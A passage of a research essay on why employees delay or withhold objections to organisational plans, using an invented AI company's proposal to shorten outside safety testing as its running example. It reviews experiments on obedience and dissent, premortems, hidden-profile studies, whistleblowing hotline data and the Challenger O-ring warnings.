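| | Complied | Refused | Reported the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for oneself | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Prediction for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

Only 14 students reported the study. Nine of them had written the message first, so 123 of the 149 wrote it altogether.

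The committee had not yet approved the study, and the experimenter told the students that the committee was still gathering information and wanted to hear from people like them. The students therefore had an anonymous way to raise concerns before the decision. It was in the same room, they had several minutes alone with it, and they had no jobs at stake, but nine in ten didn't use it. Evidently, setting up a channel early enough isn't sufficient to get people to use it.

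Those who stayed silent had heard that a committee with high standards was reviewing the study, and some may have reasonably trusted it to say no without their help. Employees can think the same way about a safety committee or a board. Relying on that body would be sensible if it knew what the employees knew, but often it won't.

Most of the students who refused to write the message didn't report the study either. Bocchiaro and colleagues noted that these students tended to make their decision in the first room and then lost interest in the study, avoiding conversation and even eye contact. It may not have occurred to them that they could do more than refuse. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit without voice. An AI researcher who asks to transfer off a project she thinks is dangerous, without telling anyone why, similarly avoids taking part but does nothing to change the plan.

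Lack of courage probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 64.5% and 9.4%. Someone who reads a description of the experiment and is asked what she would do can guess that it concerns ethics. A student in the laboratory had to work that out while a man in a suit was giving instructions. A company that asks its staff whether they would report a serious danger has the same problem, so it shouldn't treat their answers as a forecast. An employee also shouldn't put much trust in her belief that she will speak up if things get bad enough.

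Bocchiaro and colleagues measured six personality traits, including honesty and conscientiousness, and found no significant differences between the people who complied, those who refused and those who reported. With only 14 people in the reporting group, they would have missed all but large differences, and they thought detecting smaller ones would take a sample of more than 250. Still, the result gives companies no reason to expect that hiring brave people will solve the problem.

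People also seem to misjudge what leads others to speak up. Dungan, Young and Waytz polled 150 people from many professions who thought they were completing an ordinary workplace survey. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* reports that concern for others and loyalty were the key variables linked to whistleblowing, but that participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to. This casts some doubt on whether better procedures would bring objections forward, but a survey of people in their existing workplaces can't show what would happen if a workplace changed its procedures.

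Participants resisted much more often in an earlier experiment. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010), in *Defying unjust authority*, told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, who was working with the experimenters, each time he failed at a task. Most refused at some point as the insults got worse, and only 30% followed the orders throughout. This suggests that gradual escalation does not reliably lull people. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but resistance may have been higher in the earlier one partly because every new insult gave participants another chance to stop, whereas the Amsterdam students faced a single request.

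### Bad news for the person who chose the plan

Dissenters also have to persuade the person who made the decision. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a failing course of action when the bad results ought to prompt a rethink. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, studied this by having 240 business school students role-play an investment decision. He varied whether the student was responsible for an earlier investment and whether that investment had turned out well or badly. Students put the most money into the earlier choice when they were responsible for it and it had gone badly. When it had gone well, responsibility made no difference to the amount. Staw attributed this to self-justification, meaning that people spend more on a failing choice to make it look reasonable.

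If executives behave like this, a late objection faces an obstacle besides the money and promises already committed to the plan. Suppose the chief executive of the invented company has chosen four weeks of outside testing, and the engineer brings her evidence that the testers are missing dangerous behaviour. The evidence implies that her own choice has failed, and Staw's students became more committed to their original choice in that situation. Two months earlier, before she had chosen, the same evidence would have counted against one option among several, and she would have had no decision of her own to defend.

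Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two. It records one by Białek and colleagues (2021) as a failure and one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed, though it bases the second verdict on the paper's abstract alone. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. That study was preregistered, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Escalation may well occur in some circumstances, but without a clear success in three attempts, the finding is a poor basis for predicting what a particular chief executive will do.

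Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. A company could try this by giving the review of a troubled plan to someone who didn't choose it. This is easy to do and worth trying, but their result was mixed, so it may not help much. Persisting after bad news is also sometimes right, and a new reviewer may know less about the plan and mistake an ordinary setback for a failure.

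Researchers who study software projects call the reluctance to pass on bad news about a project the "mum effect," and a manager's failure to act on reported bad news the "deaf effect." The two can reinforce each other, since an engineer whose manager ignored one warning has less reason to give the next.

When release is months away, an engineer who knows of a problem can tell herself that somebody will fix it. In the last week she can't, and she may also start to worry about being blamed for having known. The approaching deadline could therefore make her more willing to report the problem just as her manager becomes less able to respond.

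The invented figures in the section on theory can illustrate this. In that example, an engineer who loses 3 if she turns out to be wrong never objects. Suppose she would also lose 0.05, through blame or guilt, by staying silent to the end. Objecting at the proposal stage would leave her 0.25 worse off, so silence would still be better. Objecting once the chief executive has a preference would leave her 0.03 worse off, and objecting at implementation only 0.01. She would then do best by waiting until implementation, when she is almost certain to be right and has a 3% chance of changing anything. In the original example, where silence has no penalty, nobody waits that long.

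Telling employees they will share the blame if they stay quiet could therefore backfire. On these figures, it produces more objections, but they come when they are nearly useless. Reducing the penalty for being wrong doesn't have this drawback.

The listener's opinion of the speaker matters too. In three laboratory studies, raters evaluated the performance of an employee who spoke up. Researchers varied three pairs of factors: how expert and how trustworthy she was; whether she offered a solution and whether she framed her message positively or negatively; and whether she spoke early or late and whether the organisation's norms favoured speaking up. At least one factor in each pair affected her rating. This means that the same objection can help one employee's career and harm another's, though it doesn't establish that objecting early is safer than objecting late. A good rating also doesn't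 guarantee influence, as when George Ball's colleagues valued his dissent on Vietnam but carried on with the war.

### Students, small sums and one sitting

The volunteers judging pennies could win up to $25 on top of their fee for turning up. The Amsterdam students received €7 or course credit for about 40 minutes. An AI researcher may have equity to lose, a visa that depends on her job, and friends on the team whose work she would be delaying. These stakes might make her even less likely to speak than the students were, but they don't establish that 9.4% is an upper limit.

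Other differences could make an AI company employee more likely to speak up than a student in the Amsterdam experiment. She has months to think, colleagues to consult, and test results that she can check again. She may have joined a safety team to raise this sort of concern, and she could probably find another job. The student heard about a disturbing study from a man who seemed to be running it, and had ten minutes to decide what to do. The experiments give no reason to think that these differences cancel out, so the 9.4% figure can't be used as an upper or lower bound for an AI company.

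The laboratory tasks also had right answers, or nearly so. An estimate of $14 for a jar holding $10 is wrong, and hardly anyone would defend a study that had ignored two people's requests to stop. At an AI company, the engineer and the head of testing might honestly disagree about whether the same four weeks of results were enough. We can learn little from an experiment on obedience about when people speak up in a disagreement like that, where the person in charge may be right.

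Most importantly, none of these experiments followed people from before a decision until after it and recorded when they first objected. The Amsterdam students could speak only before the committee decided. Staw's students made the decisions themselves, and no subordinate tried to change their minds.

An AI company could run a more relevant test itself. The next time it proposes to amend a published commitment, it could show a random half of its staff the new wording beside the current version, and the other half the new wording beside the original. Everyone would get the same reasons for the change and say privately that day whether they object, before they had much chance to discuss it. If the people who saw the original object noticeably more often, the moving baseline is probably keeping some of their colleagues quiet. If both groups object at about the same rate, the company should look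 for another explanation, such as fear of being wrong or a belief that management has already decided.

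## Experiments on drawing out objections before a decision

Since most of the Amsterdam students ignored the reporting form, a company that wants early objections may do better to ask everyone for one than to set up a reporting channel and wait. Researchers have tested several ways of asking. Some counted the reasons people gave against a plan, some checked whether groups made better choices, and a few looked at whether anyone changed the plan afterwards. These results should be considered separately, because a team can list many problems without changing its plan.

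### Premortems

In a premortem, a team that has not yet adopted a plan assumes that the plan has failed and writes down why. In the procedure Klein (2007) describes in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the team first hears the plan, and the leader then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down every possible reason, including those they would normally leave out as impolitic. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns adding a different one until the team has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

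If an engineer uses a premortem to question whether four weeks of testing is enough, being wrong should harm her reputation less than it would in an ordinary meeting, because she is doing what the leader asked rather than getting in the way. In one of Klein's examples, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out during the premortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops that military planners used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Klein helped devise the method and chose his own examples, however, so we can't judge from them how often it works.

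Klein also cited 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which he said found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. According to Collins in *The premortem*, the research showed only that people who imagined the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. If an ordinary review of the testing plan produces ten objections, a premortem might produce thirteen, but the extra three could be trivial.

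Veinott, Klein and Wiggins measured confidence instead, in a 2010 study for ISCRAM's *7th International Conference on Information Systems for Crisis Response and Management*. They had 178 people evaluate a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, using a premortem, one of three other exercises or none. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than any other condition did, and by Collins's account about twice as much as listing pros and cons. After people suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had overrated the plan, which this experiment couldn't establish.

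The best evidence on the quality of objections comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics rated the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes. They were also better at spotting the surprises from the real project on which the scenario was based.

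There is also a little evidence on how plans turn out. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with a standard military review. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less, and took no longer to plan or carry out the exercise.

Newer trials support the effect on confidence but give less reason to expect people to act. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that students who imagined a cybersecurity plan failing lost more confidence in it than students who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, working in groups made no detectable difference, but the sample of 43 students was small enough that a real difference could easily have been missed.

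Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reported four studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made them less confident, but also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. It did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. The participants worked alone on their own predictions and goals, so a team reviewing a company's plan might behave differently. But a product team could also blame outside causes, for example by writing "the customer changed its requirements" rather than "we cut the testing because we had promised a date".

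*Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams that ran a premortem early in a year-long project. On average, each team listed 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent that. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. All ten teams ran a premortem, so we can't tell whether they would have cut even less without one.

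The longest record comes from the Savannah River Site, an American nuclear facility. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* covers 39 premortems held there over almost eight years and reports that they greatly improved the teams' ability to identify risks. This is the users' own judgement, made without a comparison group, but they did find the exercise worth repeating.

### Information that only one person holds

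A group can also miss a problem because each member knows only part of it. One engineer at the invented company may know that testers wait two weeks for access to a model, and another may know that the worst flaw in the last model took a month to find. Neither fact looks alarming alone, but together they mean that four weeks is too short.

Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which group members can find the right answer only by pooling what they know. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, had groups of three students choose one of four candidates for an airline pilot job. Candidate C was the best, but the experimenters divided the information so that C looked worse than the others to each student.

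| | What each student saw | What the three knew between them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate C | 3 good points, 3 bad | 7 good points, 3 bad |
| Candidates A, B and D, each | 4 good points, 2 bad | 4 good points, 6 bad |

All three students saw the same good points about A, B and D, but each saw a different pair of bad points. For C, mostly the good points differed. The students memorised their sheets, handed them in and privately named a favourite. The experimenters used these answers to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed at the outset. They also gave every group more help than most committees get, by telling it that its members held different information and that one candidate was clearly the best.

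| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Everyone had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member favoured a wrong candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available information, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. In one group that agreed, the members named their favourites, found that they matched and chose that candidate without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups in which all three members favoured different candidates.

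Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority is powerful because it is unanimous. She says one person who challenges it frees others to disagree, even if that person is wrong. By this reasoning, an engineer can do some good by raising even a weak objection, because a colleague with a stronger one may then speak up.

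The result for groups in which nobody was right is fairly fragile. If dissent made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The experimenters also couldn't assign favourites at random, so students who preferred C after reading a sheet that made it look unpromising may have differed from the rest. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that in the original hidden-profile experiment, from 1985, groups set up to disagree did no better than the others (12% found the right answer, against 24%). Disagreement makes people talk for longer, but somebody still has to mention the decisive fact. Even in the 2006 experiment, three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without anyone favouring C chose wrongly.

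### Assigned critics and real ones

When everyone in a group agrees, one way to draw out objections is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever her own view. Experimenters have compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagree. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which each participant discussed a legal case with other people, whose arguments the experimenters had in fact written beforehand. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two of the others shared her preference for low compensation. In some versions a third, person B, argued for high compensation. Half the time this was supposedly B's real opinion, and otherwise the experimenter had supposedly asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same word for word, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come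 from whether they thought B was sincere.

An earlier comparison had suggested that a devil's advocate mostly leads people to reinforce the view they already hold. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied whether the group knew what the advocate really believed, and measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. Real dissent did better. Nemeth explains in the interview that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. An advocate can stop once she has made her case, whereas a real dissenter will want to know why you disagree.

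Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions, but they add that the extra structure might be responsible rather than the dissent. The main alternative to a devil's advocate is dialectical inquiry, in which people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions instead of only criticising the first. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two in 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

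A company with a real dissenter on its staff should avoid calling her a devil's advocate, because her colleagues may then discount her objections, as George Ball's colleagues did with his over Vietnam.

### Forecasting markets and anonymous polls

Employees may share doubts more readily as numerical estimates than by speaking up, particularly if they can do so anonymously. Google, Ford and other companies have run internal forecasting markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if outside testers report that they ran out of time on the next model, and it trades at 35 cents. Traders as a group then think the chance is roughly 35%. An engineer who thinks it is 70% expects to make 35 cents on each contract she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. The chief executive sees the price rise without learning who caused it.

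This changes the incentives that kept the engineer in the theory section quiet. She keeps whatever she earns by being right, and if she is wrong she loses 35 cents a contract rather than her reputation.

But a market needs enough traders that one enthusiast can't set the price, and a question that will be answered soon. A market therefore suits "will the testers run out of time?" much better than "will this model ever cause a catastrophe?" Employees who own shares may also be too hopeful about their company, which would bias the price. And because the price doesn't include the traders' reasons, the chief executive learns that somebody is worried, but not that the testers spend two weeks waiting for access.

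An anonymous poll is cheaper and can collect a reason with each estimate, but it doesn't reward accuracy. In a team of six, people may also recognise each other's phrasing.

### A proposal to shorten testing

Suppose the invented company's product team has written its memo comparing eight, six and four weeks of outside testing. The chief executive hasn't yet told anyone which option she favours, and nobody has promised a customer a date. Twelve people will discuss the memo. The procedure below combines the methods in an order that should suit such a meeting, but none of the experiments described here tested the whole sequence.

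Two days before the meeting, each of the twelve participants privately writes down the chance that four weeks of testing would miss a flaw serious enough to need fixing after release, and adds a sentence of explanation. Someone outside the project collects the answers and removes the names. Ten people put the chance between 5% and 20%, and the other two say 60% and 75%. Whoever runs the meeting should show all twelve numbers, because the average of 20% sounds tolerable and hides the two high estimates. The two people who gave them worked with the testers on the last model and know that its worst flaw appeared in week six.

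The evidence for this step is indirect. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups do better when their members start out disagreeing, but they didn't test whether showing people the disagreement helps. If all twelve forecasts are low, the company could invite one of the outside testers to the meeting, since she is more likely than an appointed devil's advocate to sincerely disagree.

In the premortem, the chief executive asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and four-week testing has been a disaster. Everyone spends ten minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and she reads out one of hers first, as the project manager does in Klein's version. Going first makes it easier for others to be blunt and doesn't reveal which option she prefers. Because of Gandhi's finding about blame, she asks for at least one reason that was within the company's control. The torpedo experiment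 suggests that the premortem will turn up better objections than brainstorming would, but the request about control is an untested addition.

**The leader speaks last.** The group then discusses the three options, and the chief executive gives her view only after everyone else has. Otherwise people may settle on her favourite before the two who worked with the testers have mentioned week six. The students who chose a pilot without discussing a single fact show how quickly agreement can end a discussion, though they had no leader to please. An employee who wants to protect her credibility is also less able to tailor her advice to the boss's view if she doesn't know it. Speaking last will achieve little if everyone has known for a month that the chief executive wants four weeks, so the company needs to hold the meeting before she has made up her mind.

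**A recorded answer to each objection.** Before anyone promises the customer a date, the chief executive answers each objection in writing.

| Objection | Answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The worst flaw in the last model appeared in week six | Accepted | Testing falls to six weeks instead of four, and a flaw found in the last week extends it |
| Testers spend two weeks waiting for access | Accepted | The head of testing arranges access before the six weeks begin |
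| Customers will trust the company less | Rejected, because the customers it asked cared more about a reliable date | The company asks them again after the next release |

A written answer with a name attached is meant to get somebody to act, and premortems look weakest at this. The game developers wrote down many remedies, but few of them simplified their games. A written answer should also make a good objection harder to forget, though none of these experiments tested such answers. It gives the people who lost the argument a reason to accept the result, so a company can more fairly ask them to "disagree and commit".

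Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run premortems on national security strategy, advise against keeping a record. They warn that the results might leak and weaken support for a strategy, or that participants might use the exercise to dilute it, so they ran theirs in a trusted group and wrote nothing down. An AI company has similar reasons to worry, because a list of ways its next model could fail would interest journalists and plaintiffs, and people who expect a leak may write less. The company could keep a record but leave out names and restrict who reads it, as long as everyone who objected can see the answer. Without any record, the engineer who mentioned week six would have no evidence to cite if somebody proposed four weeks again next year.

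The procedure takes part of a week and several hours of twelve people's time, and the pilot experiment suggests that real disagreement makes a meeting longer. That would be wasteful for a choice the company could reverse within two weeks. It is more reasonable for a promise to a customer or a change to a published commitment, which the company may not be able to reconsider easily later.

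## Surveys and records of reporting lines

Researchers can study silence at work by interviewing employees about times they kept quiet, or by examining records from hotlines and web forms for reporting problems. The records have dates, so researchers don't have to rely on memory as they do in interviews, but the records leave out concerns that nobody reported.

### What people say about keeping quiet

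Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, who worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a boss about a concern they thought was important. Only about half generally felt comfortable speaking up. Nine said they couldn't express disagreement with company policies or decisions, the category closest to dissent about a company's direction. Eight said they couldn't raise ethical or fairness issues.

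Most gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Their own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| A hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| A belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
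| Worry about harming or embarrassing someone else | 20% |
| A distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

None of these categories covers a lack of proof, though some people who mentioned inexperience may have meant that. Even someone who turns out to be right can get a reputation as a troublemaker, so this reputation works like the theory section's flat penalty for objecting. A company that forgives mistaken warnings may therefore still receive very few warnings unless its managers also stop treating objectors as a nuisance.

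Milliken and colleagues suggested that such a label can do lasting harm because co-workers trust the person less and leave her out of discussions, which makes her job harder and eventually hurts her career. One interviewee at a non-profit said that people had to choose which issues to raise because it was hard to regain favor after losing it. Thomson described officials making the same calculation over Vietnam.

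Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 thought that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. The researchers counted these answers only if the interviewee gave some evidence, such as remarks that co-workers had made in private. This fits Kuran's picture of people hiding the same opinion from their bosses, except that these employees had already discovered that they agreed and still didn't speak up.

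The sample was small and fairly young, and the volunteers knew the interviews were about speaking up. The 85% also includes anyone who had felt this way even once, so we can't infer how often people keep quiet or how many raised the concern later. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a larger survey of 845 line managers that points in the same direction. Only 29% of the first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

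### Unspoken rules

Some employees keep quiet because speaking up seems improper. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) used four studies, starting with interviews at a large corporation, to examine beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their finding that reluctance sometimes feels less like fear than "a sense of inappropriateness". The blog From the pages lists five such beliefs in its summary, *Implicit voice theories* (2012). Each could delay an objection to the invented company's plan for shorter testing.

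| Unspoken rule | How it could delay the engineer |
|---|---|
| Bring solid data or a solution | She waits for figures from the last model, or until she has drafted a better schedule herself |
| Don't go over the boss's head | Her objection reaches the chief executive only when her manager passes it on |
| Don't embarrass the boss | She says nothing in the meeting about the plan and waits for a private conversation |
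| Assume that the boss identifies with the current way of doing things | She expects him to take criticism personally, so she waits for the plan to run into trouble by itself |
| Speaking up harms your career | She waits until after the next promotion round, or until she has another job offer |

The delays in the table are inferences from the example, not measurements by Detert and Edmondson. Short delays can add up even if nobody is especially slow or cowardly. Suppose the memo proposing shorter testing circulates on 1 March, and the company promises a customer a delivery date on 5 April. The engineer spends three weeks getting figures and another week waiting for a private meeting with her manager. He takes two weeks to pass her objection on, so the chief executive hears it on 12 April, a week after the promise.

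Promising not to retaliate would ease fears about careers, but it wouldn't do much for an engineer who thinks it is rude to raise a problem without a solution. Her manager could ask people for doubts they can't yet prove and tell them they don't need to propose a solution. The private forecasts in the previous section work this way. Expecting a solution is particularly unhelpful in AI safety, where an engineer may find a dangerous behaviour months before anyone knows how to prevent it.

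### Days from incident to report

NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median gap between an alleged incident and the report was eight days, the same as in the previous two years. NAVEX calculated the median for each organisation and then took the median of those. When it used each organisation's average instead, the gap was 24 days. A few very late reports can cause a difference of that size. For example, if nine reports arrive after eight days and a tenth after 168, the median is eight days and the average is 24.

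The gap also varied by subject, from five days for environment, health and safety to eight for workplace conduct and 15 for accounting. In a tenth of the organisations, the typical accounting report came 151 days or more after the incident. NAVEX counts from the incident, so the gap includes any time before the reporter found out about it and doesn't necessarily reflect reluctance to report.

NAVEX sells reporting systems, and its benchmark uses data from its customers' systems. The benchmark leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, so it misses companies whose employees hardly ever use the hotline. The measured delay also excludes people who never report. Suppose 100 employees see misconduct, 40 report it within about a week and the other 60 say nothing. The records would show prompt reporting. If the company then persuaded 20 of the 60 to come forward after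 six months, its average delay would increase even though more people were speaking up.

These records measure delay in reporting misconduct much better than delay in contesting strategy. Allegations make up 92% of the reports, and the rest are inquiries. NAVEX sorts them into 24 types, including bribery, harassment, insider trading, and product quality and safety, but none is for disagreeing with a plan. There is also an "other" category, which has included complaints about too few snacks in the breakroom. An engineer who thinks four weeks of testing is too short would have to file her objection under product safety or "other."

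A disagreement about strategy also has no incident date. If the invented company breaks its rule by releasing a model after three weeks of testing, the release date is a natural starting point for measuring delay, but a proposal to change the rule has no such date. If the count starts at the announcement, someone who objects that afternoon has a delay of zero, although the decision is already settled. If it starts at the first memo, someone who objects on 31 March has a delay of 30 days, although she still has five days to change the outcome.

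Reporting systems can also be too slow to affect a decision. The median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025. If the engineer used the hotline eight days after the memo and waited the median 28 days, the answer would arrive on 6 April, the day after the company made its promise. That delay may be acceptable for a harassment complaint that needs a careful investigation, but not for an objection with a deadline. A company could use the same web form for both if it asked when the decision was due and sent urgent objections straight to the decision-maker.

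Employees made a median of 58% of their reports anonymously. Some people still say they suffer retaliation for reporting, but these complaints are hard to assess. Organisations substantiated 16% of retaliation reports, compared with a median of 44% for reports overall. Many of the accusations may be unfounded, or it may be difficult to prove why a manager gave somebody a bad assignment.

### Internal reports and later lawsuits

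The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, the highest figure NAVEX has recorded. Executives may see a rise in reports as a sign that more is going wrong. Part of the variation between companies comes from what they count. The median was 1.06 among organisations that tracked only their hotline and web form, and 2.36 among those that also logged reports made in conversation, by email or by other routes.

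Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded American firms. They found that heavier use of reporting systems went with less legal trouble. Their data also came from NAVEX, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, so this isn't independent of the benchmark. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), Stubben and Welch gave figures from an earlier version of the study:

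| Outcome when use is one standard deviation higher | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total value of settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

A standard deviation measures how much firms differ. If use followed a bell curve, a firm one standard deviation above average would use its system more than about five-sixths of other firms do. A firm that would otherwise have 50 pending lawsuits would have about two fewer the following year. A firm that would otherwise have paid $10 million in settlements over three years would pay about $8 million.

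Stubben and Welch think the reports help managers deal with problems before they end up in court. They point out that if serious misconduct were driving the numbers of both reports and lawsuits, firms with more reports should have had more lawsuits. They also found no evidence that heavier use of internal reporting systems led to more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who worry that a hotline encourages employees to complain elsewhere.

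But good management could produce both more reports and fewer lawsuits, because a competent, fair manager is easier to approach with a problem and less likely to do something that gets the firm sued. Firms that used their reporting systems heavily were also more profitable and older, and firms with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. The study therefore can't show how many lawsuits a firm would avoid by installing a better hotline. It still gives executives good reason not to treat a low number of reports as proof that everything is fine. It offers little help in judging whether early dissent improves a company's plans, since fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean wiser strategy.

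### Whether whistleblowers tried inside first

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. A common claim is that about three-quarters of award recipients first tried to raise the problem inside their company. It comes from the agency's report on fiscal 2021, when it made awards to 108 people (SEC, 2021).

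The original finding is narrower than the claim. According to a summary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, about 60% of recipients were current or former insiders, and more than 75% of those insiders had either raised their concerns internally or known that people in the company were already aware of the violations. These two groups together make up a little under half of all recipients (75% of 60% is 45%), and some of them may never have raised concerns internally themselves.

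Still, many successful whistleblowers first report their concerns internally. Seven of the eight people who received awards in fiscal 2019 had reported their concerns to the company, according to the SEC (2019). One person who received more than $114 million in October 2020 had repeatedly raised the problem internally before contacting the agency, so the tip came later than the first objection.

Award recipients are an unusual group, though. Their information was good enough to win a large case, and they had a financial reason to report internally because doing so can increase an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives no updated share of insiders who tried internal routes. It does record that 48 people received awards that year and that the agency reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had delayed unreasonably, so some people with strong evidence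 and the prospect of a large payment evidently still wait too long.

### Staff at AI companies

No representative survey appears to have been published on whether employees at frontier AI companies know about their reporting channels or trust them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has sent questionnaires to the companies themselves. A company can describe its hotline, but it can't reliably say whether employees are afraid to use it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, has collected individual cases, but these can't show how many people had similar concerns and kept quiet.

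The interviews by Milliken and colleagues give one reason to suspect that silence is also common in AI companies. The most frequent reason for silence was inexperience or low rank, and a fast-growing AI company has many new employees. But a researcher with rare skills may be much harder to intimidate than a junior accountant, so finding out how common silence is would require asking employees.

A useful survey would draw a random sample from the full staff list, and an outside organisation would collect the answers so that managers couldn't identify anyone. It would ask about misconduct and plans separately, because an employee may know where to report fraud but not whom to tell that a testing schedule is too short. It would also ask employees whether they had a concern about a recent decision, when they first heard of the plan, and when they first told someone who could act. The dates would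 show whether people who objected late had also found out late.

A low response rate would leave the survey's result very uncertain. Suppose the survey goes to 300 employees, 120 reply, and 30 of those say they withheld a concern about the decision. That is 25% of respondents, but the share of all 300 could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the other 180 withheld a concern, to 70%, if all of them did. People who distrust the company may be the least willing to answer, so a reassuring result from a minority of staff would be weak evidence that its reporting channels work.

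## Dissent procedures and their record in other organisations

Space agencies, regulators and foreign ministries have had written procedures for disagreement far longer than AI companies have, and some of their failures have become public in detail. In one of the best-documented cases, an engineer objected in writing six months before the disaster he feared.

### Challenger: six months' warning

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal that joint, and they sealed more slowly in the cold.

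Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had warned about the joints in a memo dated 31 July 1985, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. He told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, that the company had been wrong to accept flying without fear of failure while it looked for a solution. On one flight, a primary O-ring in another joint had never sealed, and the backup had eroded. If that happened in a joint between booster segments, he wrote, whether the joint held would be a "jump ball", and failure would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order".

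In his own account, also published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly says that an attempt to form a team on the problem had virtually failed on 19 July, and that the company officially formed one after his memo. The team first met on 15 August. But his boss stamped the memo "company private", the shuttle flew five more times before the accident, and few people saw the memo until Boisjoly read it to the presidential commission investigating the accident.

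His warning came well before the launch but long after NASA had chosen the design. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, cost was the selection board's main concern when NASA chose Thiokol in 1973, and selection officials singled out the company's joint design. By 1985 a redesign would have taken a long time, but NASA decided on each launch separately and could have stopped flying while the team worked.

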